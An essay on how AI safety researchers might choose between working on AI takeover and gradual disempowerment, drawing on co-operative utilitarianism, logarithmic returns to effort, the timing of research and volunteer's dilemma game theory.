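Safety research can take this form when a project needs several kinds of people. Suppose an economist and an AI researcher can each, working alone, do work worth 3 on takeover, while a study of gradual disempowerment is worth 10 if both take part and nothing if only one does. If both work on takeover, the total is 6, and if one of them switches alone, it falls to 3. Each can correctly observe that nobody is available to collaborate and keep working on takeover for an entire career.

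The philosopher J. L. Mackie thought that rational, well-meaning people who knew all this about each other would choose the best combination. Regan agreed that what they should do is in some sense obvious, but objected that the answer comes from common sense and doesn't follow from the rule that each should do what is best given the other's choice. Adding that two people in identical positions must do the same thing doesn't help either. Regan changed the figures so that the total is 3 if both push, 4 if only one does and 0 if neither does. Identical behaviour then gives at most 3, and the best plan requires them to act differently.

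In this second case, correct individual responses do lead to the best result. If both are pushing, either can raise the total by stopping, and if neither is, either can raise it by starting. The researcher's original choice works the same way, provided each extra person on a risk adds less than the one before and researchers are interchangeable. If too many people stop working on gradual disempowerment, somebody has a reason to come back, as long as people can see what the others are doing. The trap arises when the first person to join achieves almost nothing until others follow.

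Regan also proves that people who share one aim cannot face the dilemma that Bob and Sally face. Suppose each person had a choice that was best for the total whatever the others did, but the total was lower when everyone made that choice than under some other plan. If people switched from that plan to their best choices one at a time, no switch could lower the total, so the final total could not be lower than the original, which contradicts the assumption. Krueger's social dilemma is therefore a problem for companies and states that want different things. Altruistic researchers who agree about what is valuable can fail only by not coordinating, and they may be able to fix that just by talking to one another.

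Regan's own remedy is for each person to find out who else is willing and able to cooperate, and then do their part in the best plan for that group, given how everybody outside it will behave. According to *Co-operative Utilitarianism*, a blog post on the book, Whiff should not push if Poof is set on not pushing, but both should push if Poof is also looking for a partner. Regan proves that no theory can guarantee the best joint result by specifying only which acts to perform, as the usual ones do, so the theory must also require people to look for partners.

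Finding partners takes time, and a person who has to decide before finishing the search must still guess what others will do. But a researcher choosing a career has months and can write to the economist. Hayward (2023) takes the criticism further in *Doing Our “Best”?*, arguing that moral guidance can't consist only of reacting to the world as one finds it, because the reasons people accept partly shape that world. Researchers who publish the deference argument and persuade their colleagues change how many people will work on the risk, and the argument depends on that number.

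None of this refutes deference in general, but it adds a condition for work that needs a group. Before the researcher treats other people's absence as fixed, she has to ask whether they would join if she did. She can meet this condition, and the one about referrals between fields, by asking around. A social dilemma is harder to resolve, because the companies and governments she is relying on could honestly tell her that they see the danger but don't intend to act first.

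## How much others' expected effort lowers the value of one's own

If the researcher asks around and becomes fairly confident that others will take up gradual disempowerment, she still has to estimate how much that lowers the value of her own work. In the invented figures, an extra person was worth 5,000 in a field of 20 and 50 in a field of 2,000, because the table is based on logarithmic returns. The reasons for assuming logarithmic returns also show when that assumption is unsuitable.

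### Why returns might be logarithmic

Cotton-Barratt derives logarithmic returns from ignorance. He imagines a problem that people solve all at once when their total effort reaches some threshold, and not at all before then. An economical fusion reactor is one of his examples. Nobody knows where the threshold lies, even to within a factor of ten, so he treats every order of magnitude in a plausible range as equally likely. If the range runs from x to y, the chance that people have solved the problem by the time they have spent R is

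p(R) = ln(R/x) / ln(y/x)

where ln is the natural logarithm. One more unit of effort adds 1/(wR) to that chance, where w = ln(y/x) is the width of the range on a logarithmic scale.

Suppose the problem might take anything from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years. That range spans four factors of ten, so each tenfold increase in effort adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. An extra researcher-year adds about 0.11 percentage points when the total is 100, and a hundredth of that when the total is 10,000. If V is the value of solving the problem, R is the total number of researcher-years, and w is the width of the range on a natural-log scale, the marginal value of a researcher-year is V/(wR). Since w cancels when we compare different amounts of effort on the same problem, we can set it to 1 and write V/R.

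Past failure changes the calculation a little. If 10,000 researcher-years have passed without a solution, the problem isn't one of the easy ones, and the remaining probability is concentrated in a narrower range. Between 100 and 10,000 researcher-years of failed work, the value of the next year falls about 33-fold instead of 100-fold. But work that others have yet to do provides no evidence of failure, so someone forecasting that work can use V/R unchanged.

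Most fields contain many problems, and Cotton-Barratt gets roughly the same result for them. Suppose a field has ten problems that each take about 1 unit of effort to solve, ten that take 10 and ten that take 100, all equally worth solving. People who start with the easiest spend 10 units on the first ten problems, 100 on the next ten and 1,000 on the last ten. Each batch does as much good as the one before but takes ten times the effort. This result holds only if the difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, harder problems are no more valuable on average than easy ones, and no single discovery is far more valuable than the rest.

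People often don't know which problems are easy, so Cotton-Barratt also tried a model in which they work on all of them in parallel. The model had 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. Under logarithmic returns, marginal value should halve as total effort goes from 1,000 to 2,000 units. In the model it fell by a factor of only 1.4, because people had finished most of the problems and were concentrating on the few that remained. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9. He suspects that the distortion comes mostly from the model's fixed list of problems, since work in a real field tends to raise new questions.

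### Where the approximation fails

V/R is a sensible belief for someone who knows very little about a problem, but anyone who knows more should adjust it. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* pointed out that raising spending on a COVID-19 vaccine from $1 million to $2 million gave no real chance of vaccinating billions of people, whereas raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion did. Under V/R, the first million dollars would have been the most valuable, because nobody had spent anything yet. Cotton-Barratt makes a similar exception for tasks that include a predictable chunk of work. If that chunk takes 1,000 units of effort, no smaller effort can finish the task. And if a slow but reliable method would take 100,000 units, the chance of success rises sharply near that figure.

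Some problems don't get harder as people work on them. Hauling the last load of rubbish out of a backyard takes about as much work as hauling the first, so other people's help doesn't lower the value of a trip until the yard is clear. Nobody has a plan for solving some other problems, such as teleportation, so the first researcher achieves as little as the hundredth.

Where none of this applies, *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* argues that tractability differs by less than a factor of 100 between most problems. It takes as typical a problem that people have a 10% chance of solving each time they double their effort. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, about a thousand times the effort, for the same 10% chance, and most soluble problems are easier than that. One doubling would solve a problem ten times more tractable. Total effort can easily differ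 by more than a factor of 100 between problems, so a bad forecast of other people's effort can distort the ranking of problems more than a bad estimate of tractability.

Cotton-Barratt warns that the approximation is least reliable near the beginning and the end of a field. Research on gradual disempowerment, with 20 researchers, is near its beginning. Krueger thinks the problem may take a lot of work to become tractable, which would mean that the curve is still flat at this stage. If so, the figure of 5,000 for an extra researcher is too high.

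### Being unsure who else will act

Suppose there is a 20% chance that only 10 people will ever work on a risk and an 80% chance that 1,000 will. The average headcount is 802, and V/802 is about 0.00125V. But the researcher will never face a field of 802 people. She'll face one of 10, where her work is worth 0.1V, or one of 1,000, where it is worth 0.001V. The average of those values is

0.2 × 0.1V + 0.8 × 0.001V = 0.0208V

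which is about 17 times higher. Averaging the headcount first throws away the scenario that matters most, since 96% of the expected value comes from the case in which hardly anyone turns up.

| Chance that 1,000 people act, rather than 10 | Average marginal value | Field of certain size with the same value |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1V | 10 |
| 50% | 0.0505V | 20 |
| 80% | 0.0208V | 48 |
| 90% | 0.0109V | 92 |
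| 99% | 0.00199V | 503 |
| 100% | 0.001V | 1,000 |

An 80% chance that others will act therefore cuts the value of her work about fivefold, compared with being certain that no one else will. Someone who used the average headcount would cut it eightyfold. To justify a cut close to that size, she would have to be more than 99% sure that others will act.

In her case, if there is an 80% chance that the field grows from 20 people to 2,000, her work on gradual disempowerment has an expected value of 1,040, about twice the 500 for work on takeover. She should switch only if the chance of growth is above about 91%.

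Ord and Cotton-Barratt have disagreed about how sure anyone can be that others will do the work later. *Which questions can't we punt* argues that AI strategy researchers should postpone questions that far more capable, AI-assisted researchers will be able to take up later. Ord commented that if later work has a 50% chance of making a researcher's current work redundant, the value of doing that work now only halves, while at 90% it falls to a tenth. Because a person's fit for two topics often differs by more than a factor of two, he would weigh the prospect of later work alongside other considerations and not use it to rule topics out. Ord also finds it hard to be more than 90% confident that the later work will arrive in time. The people who need it may lack access to the best AI, they may need it sooner than expected, and AI may improve at engineering well before it improves at philosophy.

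Cotton-Barratt replied that more than 90% can be quite safe, because once a task becomes very easy, somebody will probably do it. Similarly, people before the industrial revolution could have predicted that much more thinking about space would happen before anyone reached the moon. This argument is plausible for analysis, which an AI can do alone, but less so for a tax or a treaty, which legislators have to agree to however easy it becomes to draft. If the remedies for gradual disempowerment are mostly political, the researcher will struggle to justify 91%.

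Ord's reasoning also implies how to divide work across a whole field. With logarithmic returns, a topic with a 90% chance of becoming redundant should get a tenth as much total work as an equally important topic with no chance of this. At 80%, it should get a fifth. By the second ratio, if 200 people work on takeover, about 40 should work on gradual disempowerment, but in the invented figures only 20 do. If another 20 joined them, the researcher would have no reason to prefer gradual disempowerment.

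All this depends on how few people would work on the problem in the bad case. If 200 people would work on gradual disempowerment even when the big response fails to come, her expected value is 140, well below the 500 for takeover. Ord noted the same weakness in his own example, which had either an overwhelming amount of later work or almost none. The low end of the plausible range is therefore the number worth forecasting, and people tend to skip it when they say that others will handle the problem.

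Cotton-Barratt made another objection, which Ord accepted. The work pays off mainly if help doesn't come, so one should ask what it could achieve then. A research paper on gradual disempowerment may not change much if economists and civil servants ignore the problem because companies already have power over the institutions that employ them, but it could matter a lot if they ignore it because nobody has given them a usable measure of human influence. The researcher might also be able to make the neglect less likely by getting the economists interested.

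### If the others are choosing well

So far the number of people in each field has been taken as given, but people may have good reasons for choosing their fields. A simple model shows what this changes. Let the good done in a field be (a + u) × ln(r), where r is the number of people in it, a is the part of its importance and tractability that the researcher can see, and u is the part she can't. An extra person is then worth (a + u)/r. If people choose fields without regard to u, her best guess for u is zero and a small field is a good sign, because with equal a, an extra person is worth ten times as much in a field a tenth the size.

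Now suppose that everyone else is rational, knows u and shares her values. They will keep moving from fields where an extra person does less good to fields where one does more, until no move helps. With 1,100 people and two fields whose true scores are 10 and 1, they end up with 1,000 in one and 100 in the other. An extra person is worth 0.01 in either. The smaller field is ten times more neglected and no better at the margin. Fields with nobody in them are worse still, because people would have joined if the first person there could do more than 0.01. (Strictly, a logarithm makes the first person infinitely valuable, which is one more sign that it fails near zero.)

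In the model, if everyone else is choosing well, a person does as much good by joining one occupied field as another, so she can choose by talent or at random. Expecting others to behave rationally is therefore no reason to leave a risk alone, though people sometimes treat it as one. Step 5 of the deference argument, which says that her effort is worth more elsewhere, is false in this case.

Deference needs the others to be rational about one risk and not about the other. In the researcher's case, they must put too many people on gradual disempowerment, relative to what the work there can achieve, or too few on takeover. That could happen. Economists have professional reasons to study wages and ownership, and fewer reasons to study an AI system that deceives its developers. Davidson's point about postponable work is another possible asymmetry, if others ignore it. But "people will see the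 problem and respond sensibly" is a reason for indifference until somebody adds why they would respond less sensibly to takeover. (If they also respond to her own choice of field, her arrival may simply displace somebody.)

The model also shows why a small field can be a warning. Suppose AI takeover and gradual disempowerment look equally promising to a researcher, with 200 people working on takeover and 20 on gradual disempowerment. If the others chose blindly, an extra person is worth ten times as much on gradual disempowerment. If they chose well, they know something that makes it ten times less promising, and an extra person is worth the same on either risk. If she gives each possibility a 50% chance, work on gradual disempowerment is still 5.5 times as valuable in expectation. Low numbers therefore weaken the case for a neglected field, but merely suspecting that others know something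 is far from enough to cancel it.

Low spending can make a problem look like a good opportunity to an outsider who doesn't know about a mundane obstacle to funding it. In the comments on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range*, someone who had looked into adapting to extreme heat as a cause for donors reported that it couldn't absorb money because no organisations were working on it. Their other example was air pollution in China, where rules on foreign funding might stop a donor from spending anything on even a brilliant idea.

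A researcher can judge a neglected problem better if she knows why few people work on it, not just how many do. Suppose other people choose well by their own values but care about an outcome only a fifth as much as she does. They stop adding effort when, by their values, an extra person would do as much good on this problem as elsewhere. By her values, that person would do five times as much good on this problem. The low numbers then aren't evidence that the problem is intractable. They also aren't evidence of this if people lacked the time to look into it, which is the reason some gave for passing over gradual disempowerment. People who never looked at a problem can't have learned anything bad about it. If instead a dozen economists had spent a year on it and gone back to their old work, she ought to ask them why.

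*Against neglectedness* goes through Wikipedia's list of animal charities based in Britain and finds that 4 of the 76 appear to focus on factory farming, which its author thinks most effective altruists would consider by far the most important near-term issue in the area. The essay also notes that some climate activists campaign for nuclear power while others campaign against it. Both groups add to the total spent on climate change, though their efforts may partly cancel out. The charity count assumes that donors share the author's priorities, and many probably give because they like donkeys or cats. Even so, it is a good reason not to assume that others have found the right balance.

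### When other people's work makes yours worth more

*Against neglectedness* raises a more basic objection to V/R. For some problems, nearly all the value comes when the work is finished, as with a vaccine that protects nobody until it is complete. The essay argues that if a breakthrough needs a fixed number of hours, somebody has to put in the hard hours as well as the easy ones, so every hour counts equally and diminishing returns are largely irrelevant.

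Yet Cotton-Barratt's model also describes a problem that yields nothing until it is solved, and it produces diminishing returns. The difference depends on how precisely people know the amount of work needed. If nobody can say within a factor of ten how much work a breakthrough needs, each extra year of work is less likely to be decisive than the one before. If people know the amount quite precisely, the value of joining depends on how close the others will get. A project that needs exactly 100 researchers gains from one more only when exactly 99 others join. Suppose a researcher's forecast of how many others will join follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. If it centres on 99, the chance that she makes the difference is about 4%. If it centres on 79 or 119, the chance is about 0.5%. Her work therefore becomes about seven times as valuable as the centre of her forecast rises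 from 79 to 99, and loses value as it rises further.

Fields can also have increasing returns for ordinary reasons. *Against neglectedness* lists several:

- Larger organisations can do the same work more cheaply.
- An organisation with a track record can take on risky projects that would have sunk it in its first year.
- A field may need a lot of groundwork before anybody can tell which projects are worth doing.

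The groundwork matters most for gradual disempowerment. If the first twenty people work out how to measure human influence over an economy, the twenty-first can use the measure and may get more done than any of them did. Someone who avoids the field because twenty people have joined it assumes that their work lowers the value of hers, when it actually raises it. Her situation is the one in Regan's example where neither Whiff nor Poof pushes the button, and she should look for partners.

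In a reply to the essay, a member of 80,000 Hours suggested measuring a field's effective resources as the square root of funding times the square root of talent, which would capture cases where money arrives without people and makes an extra person more valuable. Whether money has this effect depends on how progress scales with effective resources. If progress is proportional to them, quadrupling the funding doubles what an extra researcher adds. If progress is logarithmic, extra funding doesn't change what an extra researcher adds, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. In both cases, a foundation's plan to spend heavily on gradual disempowerment is no reason for a researcher to stay out, except to the extent that the money brings in other researchers.

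A high value of 1/R speaks for extra work only where returns diminish, as MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, point out. Under constant returns, the usual definitions even make a problem more "tractable" as people pile in, because a 1% increase in a large workforce is a lot of people. They propose an alternative split. Let W₀ be the total work the problem needs and X₀ the progress that counts as a full solution. Then

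progress per extra unit of work = (X₀/W₀) × leverage

The ratio X₀/W₀ is the average progress per unit of work over the whole problem, and leverage is the progress from the next unit divided by that average. If a problem needs 1,000 researcher-years, the average researcher-year solves 0.1% of it. If the next researcher-year would solve 0.5%, leverage is 5. Leverage falls with extra work if returns diminish and stays at 1 if they are constant. In a field that still needs groundwork, it starts below 1 and rises.

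The revision directs attention to what the next person would do, though it doesn't make the estimate any easier, since few people could say how much work gradual disempowerment needs in total. Headcounts are easier to find, which is probably why people keep using them, and they are a reasonable proxy for leverage in a field that already has methods and results. In a field of twenty people without either, she would learn more by asking them how they would use one more person.

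### Early work and late work

If most other researchers will arrive later, they may redo a researcher's current work or build on it. In his essay on the timing of labour, Ord gives serial depth as a reason to start early, but he also explains that early work can be wasted because of a problem he calls nearsightedness. Somebody might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer, then find that another risk was more pressing or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done when he was writing was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

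He thought other kinds of early work could be worth ten times more than late work. Course setting, his term for finding out which direction to take and switching to it, brings benefits for longer if it happens sooner. The same is true of training, or anything else that permanently improves a person or an organisation. Growth may be the most valuable, since an early hour spent drawing people into a field could well produce a hundred hours of work later.

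For this kind of work, expected help from others raises the value of one's own effort. Suppose 2,000 people will certainly join the field of gradual disempowerment. In the invented figures, the researcher's work as one more member of the field would be worth 50, a tenth of what she would achieve on takeover. But if work she does now makes the 2,000 just 1% more productive, she adds the equivalent of 20 people, worth 1,000 in total. That is twice the value of takeover work, and it depends entirely on the others joining. However, few researchers redirect a whole field, and an early researcher's mistake can also make the others 1% less productive.

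The same issue arises when the later workers are AI systems. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a 2025 comment, contrasts two ways AI labour might combine with human research. In the additive model, AI work is added to human work, so if there are 20 units of human work and 2,000 of AI work, an extra human unit is worth V/2,020, about a hundredth of its value without AI. In the multiplicative model, AI multiplies what people already understand, perhaps because somebody has to direct the research and judge the results. With logarithmic returns, the multiplier doesn't affect the value of an extra human unit, which is still V/20 however productive the AI becomes. Running experiments looks additive, while knowing the subject well enough to spot a bad answer is closer to multiplicative, at least until AI can do that too.

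*Which questions can't we punt* applies such reasoning to a list of topics. It defines the early period as lasting until a month or two after humanity's capacity for strategy research reaches 100 times today's level, and guesses that this will take about five years, with a range of one and a half to fifteen. It argues that people should generally postpone questions that can wait until then, after a brief first look in case the help doesn't come. It would mostly postpone the alignment of superintelligent AI, among other topics. The topics to study now include how AI will affect human institutions and which of society's checks and balances will stop working as AI takes on a larger role, because people need to repair the checks before they fail.

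Davidson would start with takeover and leave disempowerment for later, so this list partly reverses his order. The two views differ less than this suggests, because the list also includes current work on whether AI might seek power before it becomes superintelligent, and some of the legal questions it postpones concern a late stage of disempowerment. Only some parts of each risk are urgent, so the researcher would do better to compare individual parts than the two risks as wholes.

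Uncertainty about when the danger will arrive gives her another reason to act early, because few people will have worked on a risk that comes soon. Cotton-Barratt made this point, and Ord later added it to his essay in a note. Suppose there is a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, after 100 people have worked on a risk, and an 80% chance that it arrives later, after 10,000 have. The early scenario contributes 0.002V to the expected value of direct work done now, and the late one contributes 0.00008V. The late scenario is four times as likely but accounts for about 4% of the total.

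The 20% is Ord's figure, from Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, which gives his median date for transformative AI as 2038 and his 80% interval as 3 to 100 years. In 2014 he used surveys that put human-level AI 25 to 35 years off. The shorter wait weakens his old case for postponing specific research, since there is less time to learn what matters. But he doesn't want everybody to prepare for the early scenario, because he thinks people who already work on AI risk are hedging heavily against it and may be betting on it. According to Wiblin's summary of an August 2026 interview, Ord agrees that work aimed at short timelines is more neglected but still favours a balanced portfolio.

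His reason is that slow projects can multiply the amount of work done later. Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to ask people to pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have joined. If an hour of recruiting now yields a hundred hours of work in the late scenario, it is worth 0.8V × 100/10,000, or 0.008V, almost four times as much as an hour of direct work. A hundredfold return is optimistic, and the return is lower for any field that has already reached the people who are easiest to interest. Few economists seem to have taken up gradual disempowerment, so the field has probably not reached those people yet. Persuading a few more economists to work on it could be worth more than a paper of her own, even if she then works on takeover instead.

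## What the volunteer's dilemma predicts

So far the researcher has had to guess how likely others are to act. The researcher can use game theory to estimate this by working out what the others would do if each of them made the same calculation about everyone else.

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) studies a game in which one person's act is enough. N players choose at the same time, without talking, whether to act. If at least one of them acts, every player gets a benefit U. Each player who acts loses K, which is less than U. A second volunteer also loses K but adds nothing. If nobody acts, everyone gets zero.

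For example, ten neighbours lose power, and the electricity company will repair the fault once somebody rings. Having the lights back is worth 100 to each neighbour, and the time and irritation of ringing subtract 20 for whoever does it. A neighbour who knew that nobody else would ring should ring and get 80. If she knew that somebody else would, she should not ring and get the full 100. Her best choice depends on what the others do, whereas Bob did better by keeping his money whatever Sally did about the radio station.

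### One known volunteer, or ten people guessing

If all ten expect the woman at number 7 to ring, and she does, none of them gains by doing anything different. This is one of ten such equilibria, one for each neighbour. In each of them the lights come back and only one person has to ring. But neighbours who have never spoken can't tell which equilibrium they are in, and nothing in the game determines which.

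People with nothing to distinguish them may all follow the same rule, and here that rule has to be random. Let q be the probability that each player abstains. A player who acts gets U − K for certain. One who abstains gets U unless all N − 1 others abstain too, which is worth U(1 − q^(N−1)) on average. She will leave the choice to chance only if the two are equal:

U − K = U(1 − q^(N−1))

This gives q^(N−1) = K/U, so each player abstains with probability

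q = (K/U)^(1/(N−1))

and nobody acts with probability

q^N = (K/U)^(N/(N−1))

For the neighbours, K/U is 0.2:

| Players | Chance that each acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 10 | 16.4% | 16.7% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 19.7% |

Larger groups fail more often, even though they contain more people who could ring. A player is indifferent between ringing and abstaining only if there is a 20% chance that all the others abstain, regardless of group size. The lights stay off if she abstains too, so the chance of failure is 20% times her own chance of abstaining. She abstains 20% of the time in a pair and 98% of the time in a group of 100, so the chance of failure rises from 4% to almost 20%.

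In the random equilibrium, each player also gets only 80 on average, the same as she would get by ringing for certain. If everyone knew that number 7 would ring, number 7 would get 80 and the other nine would get 100. Weesie and Franzen (1998), in *Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma*, note that some game theorists doubt for this reason that the random equilibrium is rational. Under the economist John Harsanyi's theory, every player should volunteer, since that guarantees the same 80. But if all ten did so, nine of the calls would be wasted, and any one caller would have got 100 by not ringing.

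Hardly anyone chooses a career at random, so the probabilities in the volunteer's dilemma can be read as what others believe about a person whose reasons they can't see. A researcher may have a firm private reason to stay in her current job while her colleagues, who know only how often people like her change fields, put her chance of moving at 16%.

### Players who all want the same thing

The neighbours are selfish, but safety researchers often aren't. In an impartial version of the game, every player wants to maximise total value. Let W be the value of getting the task done, summed over everyone who benefits, and let K be the value of the other work that each person on the task gives up. If m people do the task, where m is at least one, total value changes by W − mK compared with everyone staying in their current work.

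An impartial person who acts gives up K and adds W to the total if nobody else acts. She is indifferent when W × q^(N−1) = K, which is Diekmann's condition with W in place of U. If the ten neighbours cared about one another as much as about themselves, W would be 1,000 instead of 100, and K/W would be 0.02. Each would then ring 35% of the time, and the chance that nobody rings and the street stays dark would fall from 16.7% to 1.3%.

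No rule that all of them could follow independently would do better. A rule with abstention probability q produces a total of

W(1 − q^N) − NK(1 − q)

on average. Its slope is zero where NW × q^(N−1) = NK, which gives the same q as before. The economist Andrew McLennan proved in 1998 that this holds generally: when interchangeable players share one aim, the best rule they can all follow is an equilibrium. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, extended the result to rules that a group can't improve by small shared adjustments. They prove that once a group has settled on such a rule, no member can do better by departing from it alone, even by a large change.

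Under this condition, the researcher should leave the task to others if the chance that nobody else does it is below K/W. In the invented figures from earlier, her work on gradual disempowerment was worth 5,000 if no large response came, against 500 for work on takeover. K/W is then 0.1, so she needs to be at least 90% sure that somebody else will act before leaving the task to them. This is close to the 91% from the logarithmic calculation. But ten people could each be correctly 90% sure that one of the others will act, and the task would still go undone 8% of the time.

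When K is much smaller than W, the task is rarely left undone. Ten impartial people leave it undone 0.6% of the time if K/W is 0.01, and 0.05% if it is 0.001. This supports a confident form of the deference argument for dangers that take little effort to deal with and would do great harm if ignored, such as telling a company that its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are on a public server.

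When researchers choose between two serious risks, the work they give up is also valuable. Suppose research on gradual disempowerment needs a usable measure of human influence over the economy. One researcher can build the measure, which is worth 1,000, and a second version would add nothing. Ten researchers could do the job, and each would otherwise do work on takeover worth 500. K/W is then 500/1,000, or 0.5, so each researcher takes on the job with probability 7.4%, and there is a 46% chance that nobody does.

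| Researchers who could do it | Chance that each does | Chance that nobody does | Expected net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0.50W |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 0.25W |
| 10 | 7.4% | 46% | 0.17W |
| 100 | 0.7% | 50% | 0.15W |

These are the best results that impartial people can get from a shared rule. The expected net value for ten researchers, 0.17W, is about a third of the 0.5W they would get if they knew which of them would work on the problem. They would also do better if only one of the ten had heard of the problem and she knew she was the only one.

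Recruiting another person doesn't help. An eleventh person who was certain to build the measure would make a difference only in the 46% of cases in which none of the ten builds it, so she would add 0.46W on average, less than the 0.5W her other work is worth. Recruiting her would be worthwhile if the ten knew about her and dropped their own plans, but then one of the ten could have built the measure just as well.

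The remedy is to assign the task to somebody. Emmons and colleagues prove a general version of this too. In all but exceptional games, if players share an aim and their best common rule has them choose at random, some of them could raise the total by changing their odds together in different directions. Their example of two self-driving taxis with two groups of passengers to collect has the same form as the case of the two altruistic researchers who tossed coins to choose between two risks. If each group served is worth 1, the taxis get 1.5 on average by tossing coins, and 2 every time if they agree which group each will collect.

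Diekmann likewise concluded that only free communication gives the game a definite rational answer. Selfish players may still argue about who should volunteer, and economists have designed rules to settle this. The rules in Goldlücke and Tröger's *The multiple-volunteers principle*, for example, can assign an unpleasant task to somebody who didn't volunteer. Impartial researchers who agree about W and K may need only a short conversation.

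### Twenty people who think alike

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter invented the Platonia dilemma in the 1980s. In it, a rich eccentric writes to twenty people who can't confer and offers a billion dollars to whoever sends in their name, provided that only one of them does. Replying costs nothing and can only improve a person's own chances, so on the usual analysis all twenty reply and nobody gets the money.

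Hofstadter thought that perfectly rational people would do better. If they know that they all reason in the same way, each can expect the others to reach the same conclusion as her, so she is in effect choosing a rule for all twenty. The best rule is to reply with a probability of one in twenty, in which case exactly one person replies about 38% of the time. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality.

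For the selfish neighbours, superrationality means choosing the q that is best for each of them when all ten use it. This gives q^(N−1) = K/(NU) = 0.02, the same rule that impartial neighbours would follow. Each would get about 92 on average, compared with 80 in the ordinary equilibrium. Diekmann saw superrationality as a possible way out of the trap, but objected that it isn't an equilibrium. If a neighbour believed that the other nine were following the rule, she would see only a 2% chance that they all abstain. By ringing she would gain 2 on average but lose 20, so she would not ring.

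The reply is that if she stays home for that reason, so will everyone who thinks as she does. Philosophers still disagree about whether this should persuade her. Impartial researchers can ignore the dispute, because for them the same rule is already an equilibrium. The dispute matters more for companies or governments with different goals, but they are seldom similar enough for one to predict another's decision from its own.

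Emmons and colleagues expect symmetric games to be common among AI systems that run the same code or use the same learned parameters. If a company asks a thousand copies of one model to pick the most neglected safety question, the copies may well all pick the same one, which would then no longer be neglected. The company can easily avoid this by giving each copy a different list of questions to choose from.

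A group without assigned roles should sometimes choose a task that doesn't require different roles. In another of their examples, ten robots earn 1 if all of them take action a, slightly more than 1 if exactly one takes action b and the other nine take action c, and nothing otherwise. If the robots try for the larger reward with a shared random rule, they succeed at most 39% of the time, so they do much better by all choosing a. Researchers who can't find out what others are doing have a similar reason to prefer work that keeps its value if somebody else does it too.

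### Unequal costs

The ten researchers were interchangeable, but real researchers differ in how good their alternatives are. The effect of these differences depends on who knows about them.

If everyone knows what each person would give up by acting, the obvious person to act is the one who would give up least. In the random equilibrium, that person is the least likely to act. Suppose two selfish players, Ann and Ben, each value having the task done at 100, and Ann would give up 10 by acting while Ben would give up 50. Ann is indifferent between acting and abstaining only if Ben abstains 10% of the time, and Ben is indifferent only if Ann abstains 50% of the time. So Ben acts 90% of the time and Ann acts only half the time, even though she would give up a fifth as much. Each player's chance of acting depends on what the other would give up, which makes the equilibrium hard to believe as a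 forecast once people differ visibly.

Things go much better when people differ and each knows only her own cost. Return to the measure of human influence, but let the value of each researcher's other work lie anywhere between 0 and W, with every value equally likely. The average is still 0.5W. Now each of them can follow a cutoff rule, taking on the task if her other work is worth less than some amount k and leaving it otherwise. Someone exactly at the cutoff should be indifferent. With W set to 1, that requires

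k = (1 − k)^(N−1)

For ten researchers k is about 0.18, so each has an 18% chance of taking it on. The chance that nobody does is 14%, compared with 46% when the researchers were identical, and the expected net value rises from 0.17W to 0.70W. With 100 researchers, the chance that nobody takes it on falls to 3%. Differences between people partly substitute for assigning the work, because those who step forward are mostly the ones who give up little by doing so.

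Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma*, conclude more generally that when costs are private, the average benefit per person always rises as a group grows, although the chance of success may go up or down. In the limit, everyone does as well as a lone player with the lowest possible cost. *Efficient Ethical Rules for Volunteer's Dilemmas* looks for the best shared rule, meaning the one people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", before they learned their own costs.

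The researcher therefore needs to know how her K compares with that of the other people who could do the work. A trained economist who has just finished a project and has no strong ideas about takeover has a lower K than most of her colleagues. If she leaves the measure to others, they would probably have to give up more than she would. Someone in the middle of promising work on takeover can more easily justify declining.

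### Waiting to see who moves

Diekmann's players choose once and simultaneously, but people deciding whether to work on a risk can usually wait to see whether anybody else starts. Bliss and Nalebuff (1984), in *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing*, modelled this as a waiting game in which each person knows only her own cost of acting and decides how long to hold out. People with low costs act first, so the task tends to go to somebody well placed to do it, but only after a delay. Weesie (1993) showed that if all the costs are public, the best-placed person acts immediately because she knows that the others will outwait her.

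Identical selfish players can each lose as much by waiting as they would have spent by acting. Suppose ten AI companies each lose 1 unit a month because nobody has built a shared test for some dangerous capability, and building it would cost 12. A company that waits another month loses 1 but saves 12 if a rival builds the test, so it is willing to wait only if there is about a one in twelve chance each month that a rival will. At those odds, the test takes 10.8 months to appear on average. Each company then loses an average of 10.8 from the delay and pays 1.2 as its average share of the building cost, for a total of 12, the same as if it had built the test alone on the first day.

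With two companies the average wait would be 6 months, and it never exceeds 12 months however many companies there are. Bergstrom (2017), in *The Good Samaritan and Traffic on the Road to Jericho*, finds something similar for travellers who pass a person in trouble one after another. Once traffic is heavy enough, each traveller becomes less likely to stop as traffic increases. If the travellers are identical, this offsets the increase in their number, and the expected wait for help stays the same. If some find it easier to stop than others do, help comes sooner on a busier road.

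Campos-Mercade (2020), in *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect*, divides the waiting into periods and adds a deadline. In each period, every bystander helps with a probability that has the same form as Diekmann's, except that the loss from one more period of delay affects the benefit. In larger groups, people should help later and less often, and the victim should be worse off. He points out that the prediction about the victim depends heavily on the assumption that bystanders are identical, and that this prediction failed in his experiment.

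Waiting games are much less wasteful when the players are impartial. A selfish company gains 12 when a rival builds the test, but an impartial researcher gains nothing when a colleague with the same alternatives takes on a task in her place. Her only reason to hold back is that several people might start at once. If researchers can see one another's choices, they can also try again after a year in which nobody starts.

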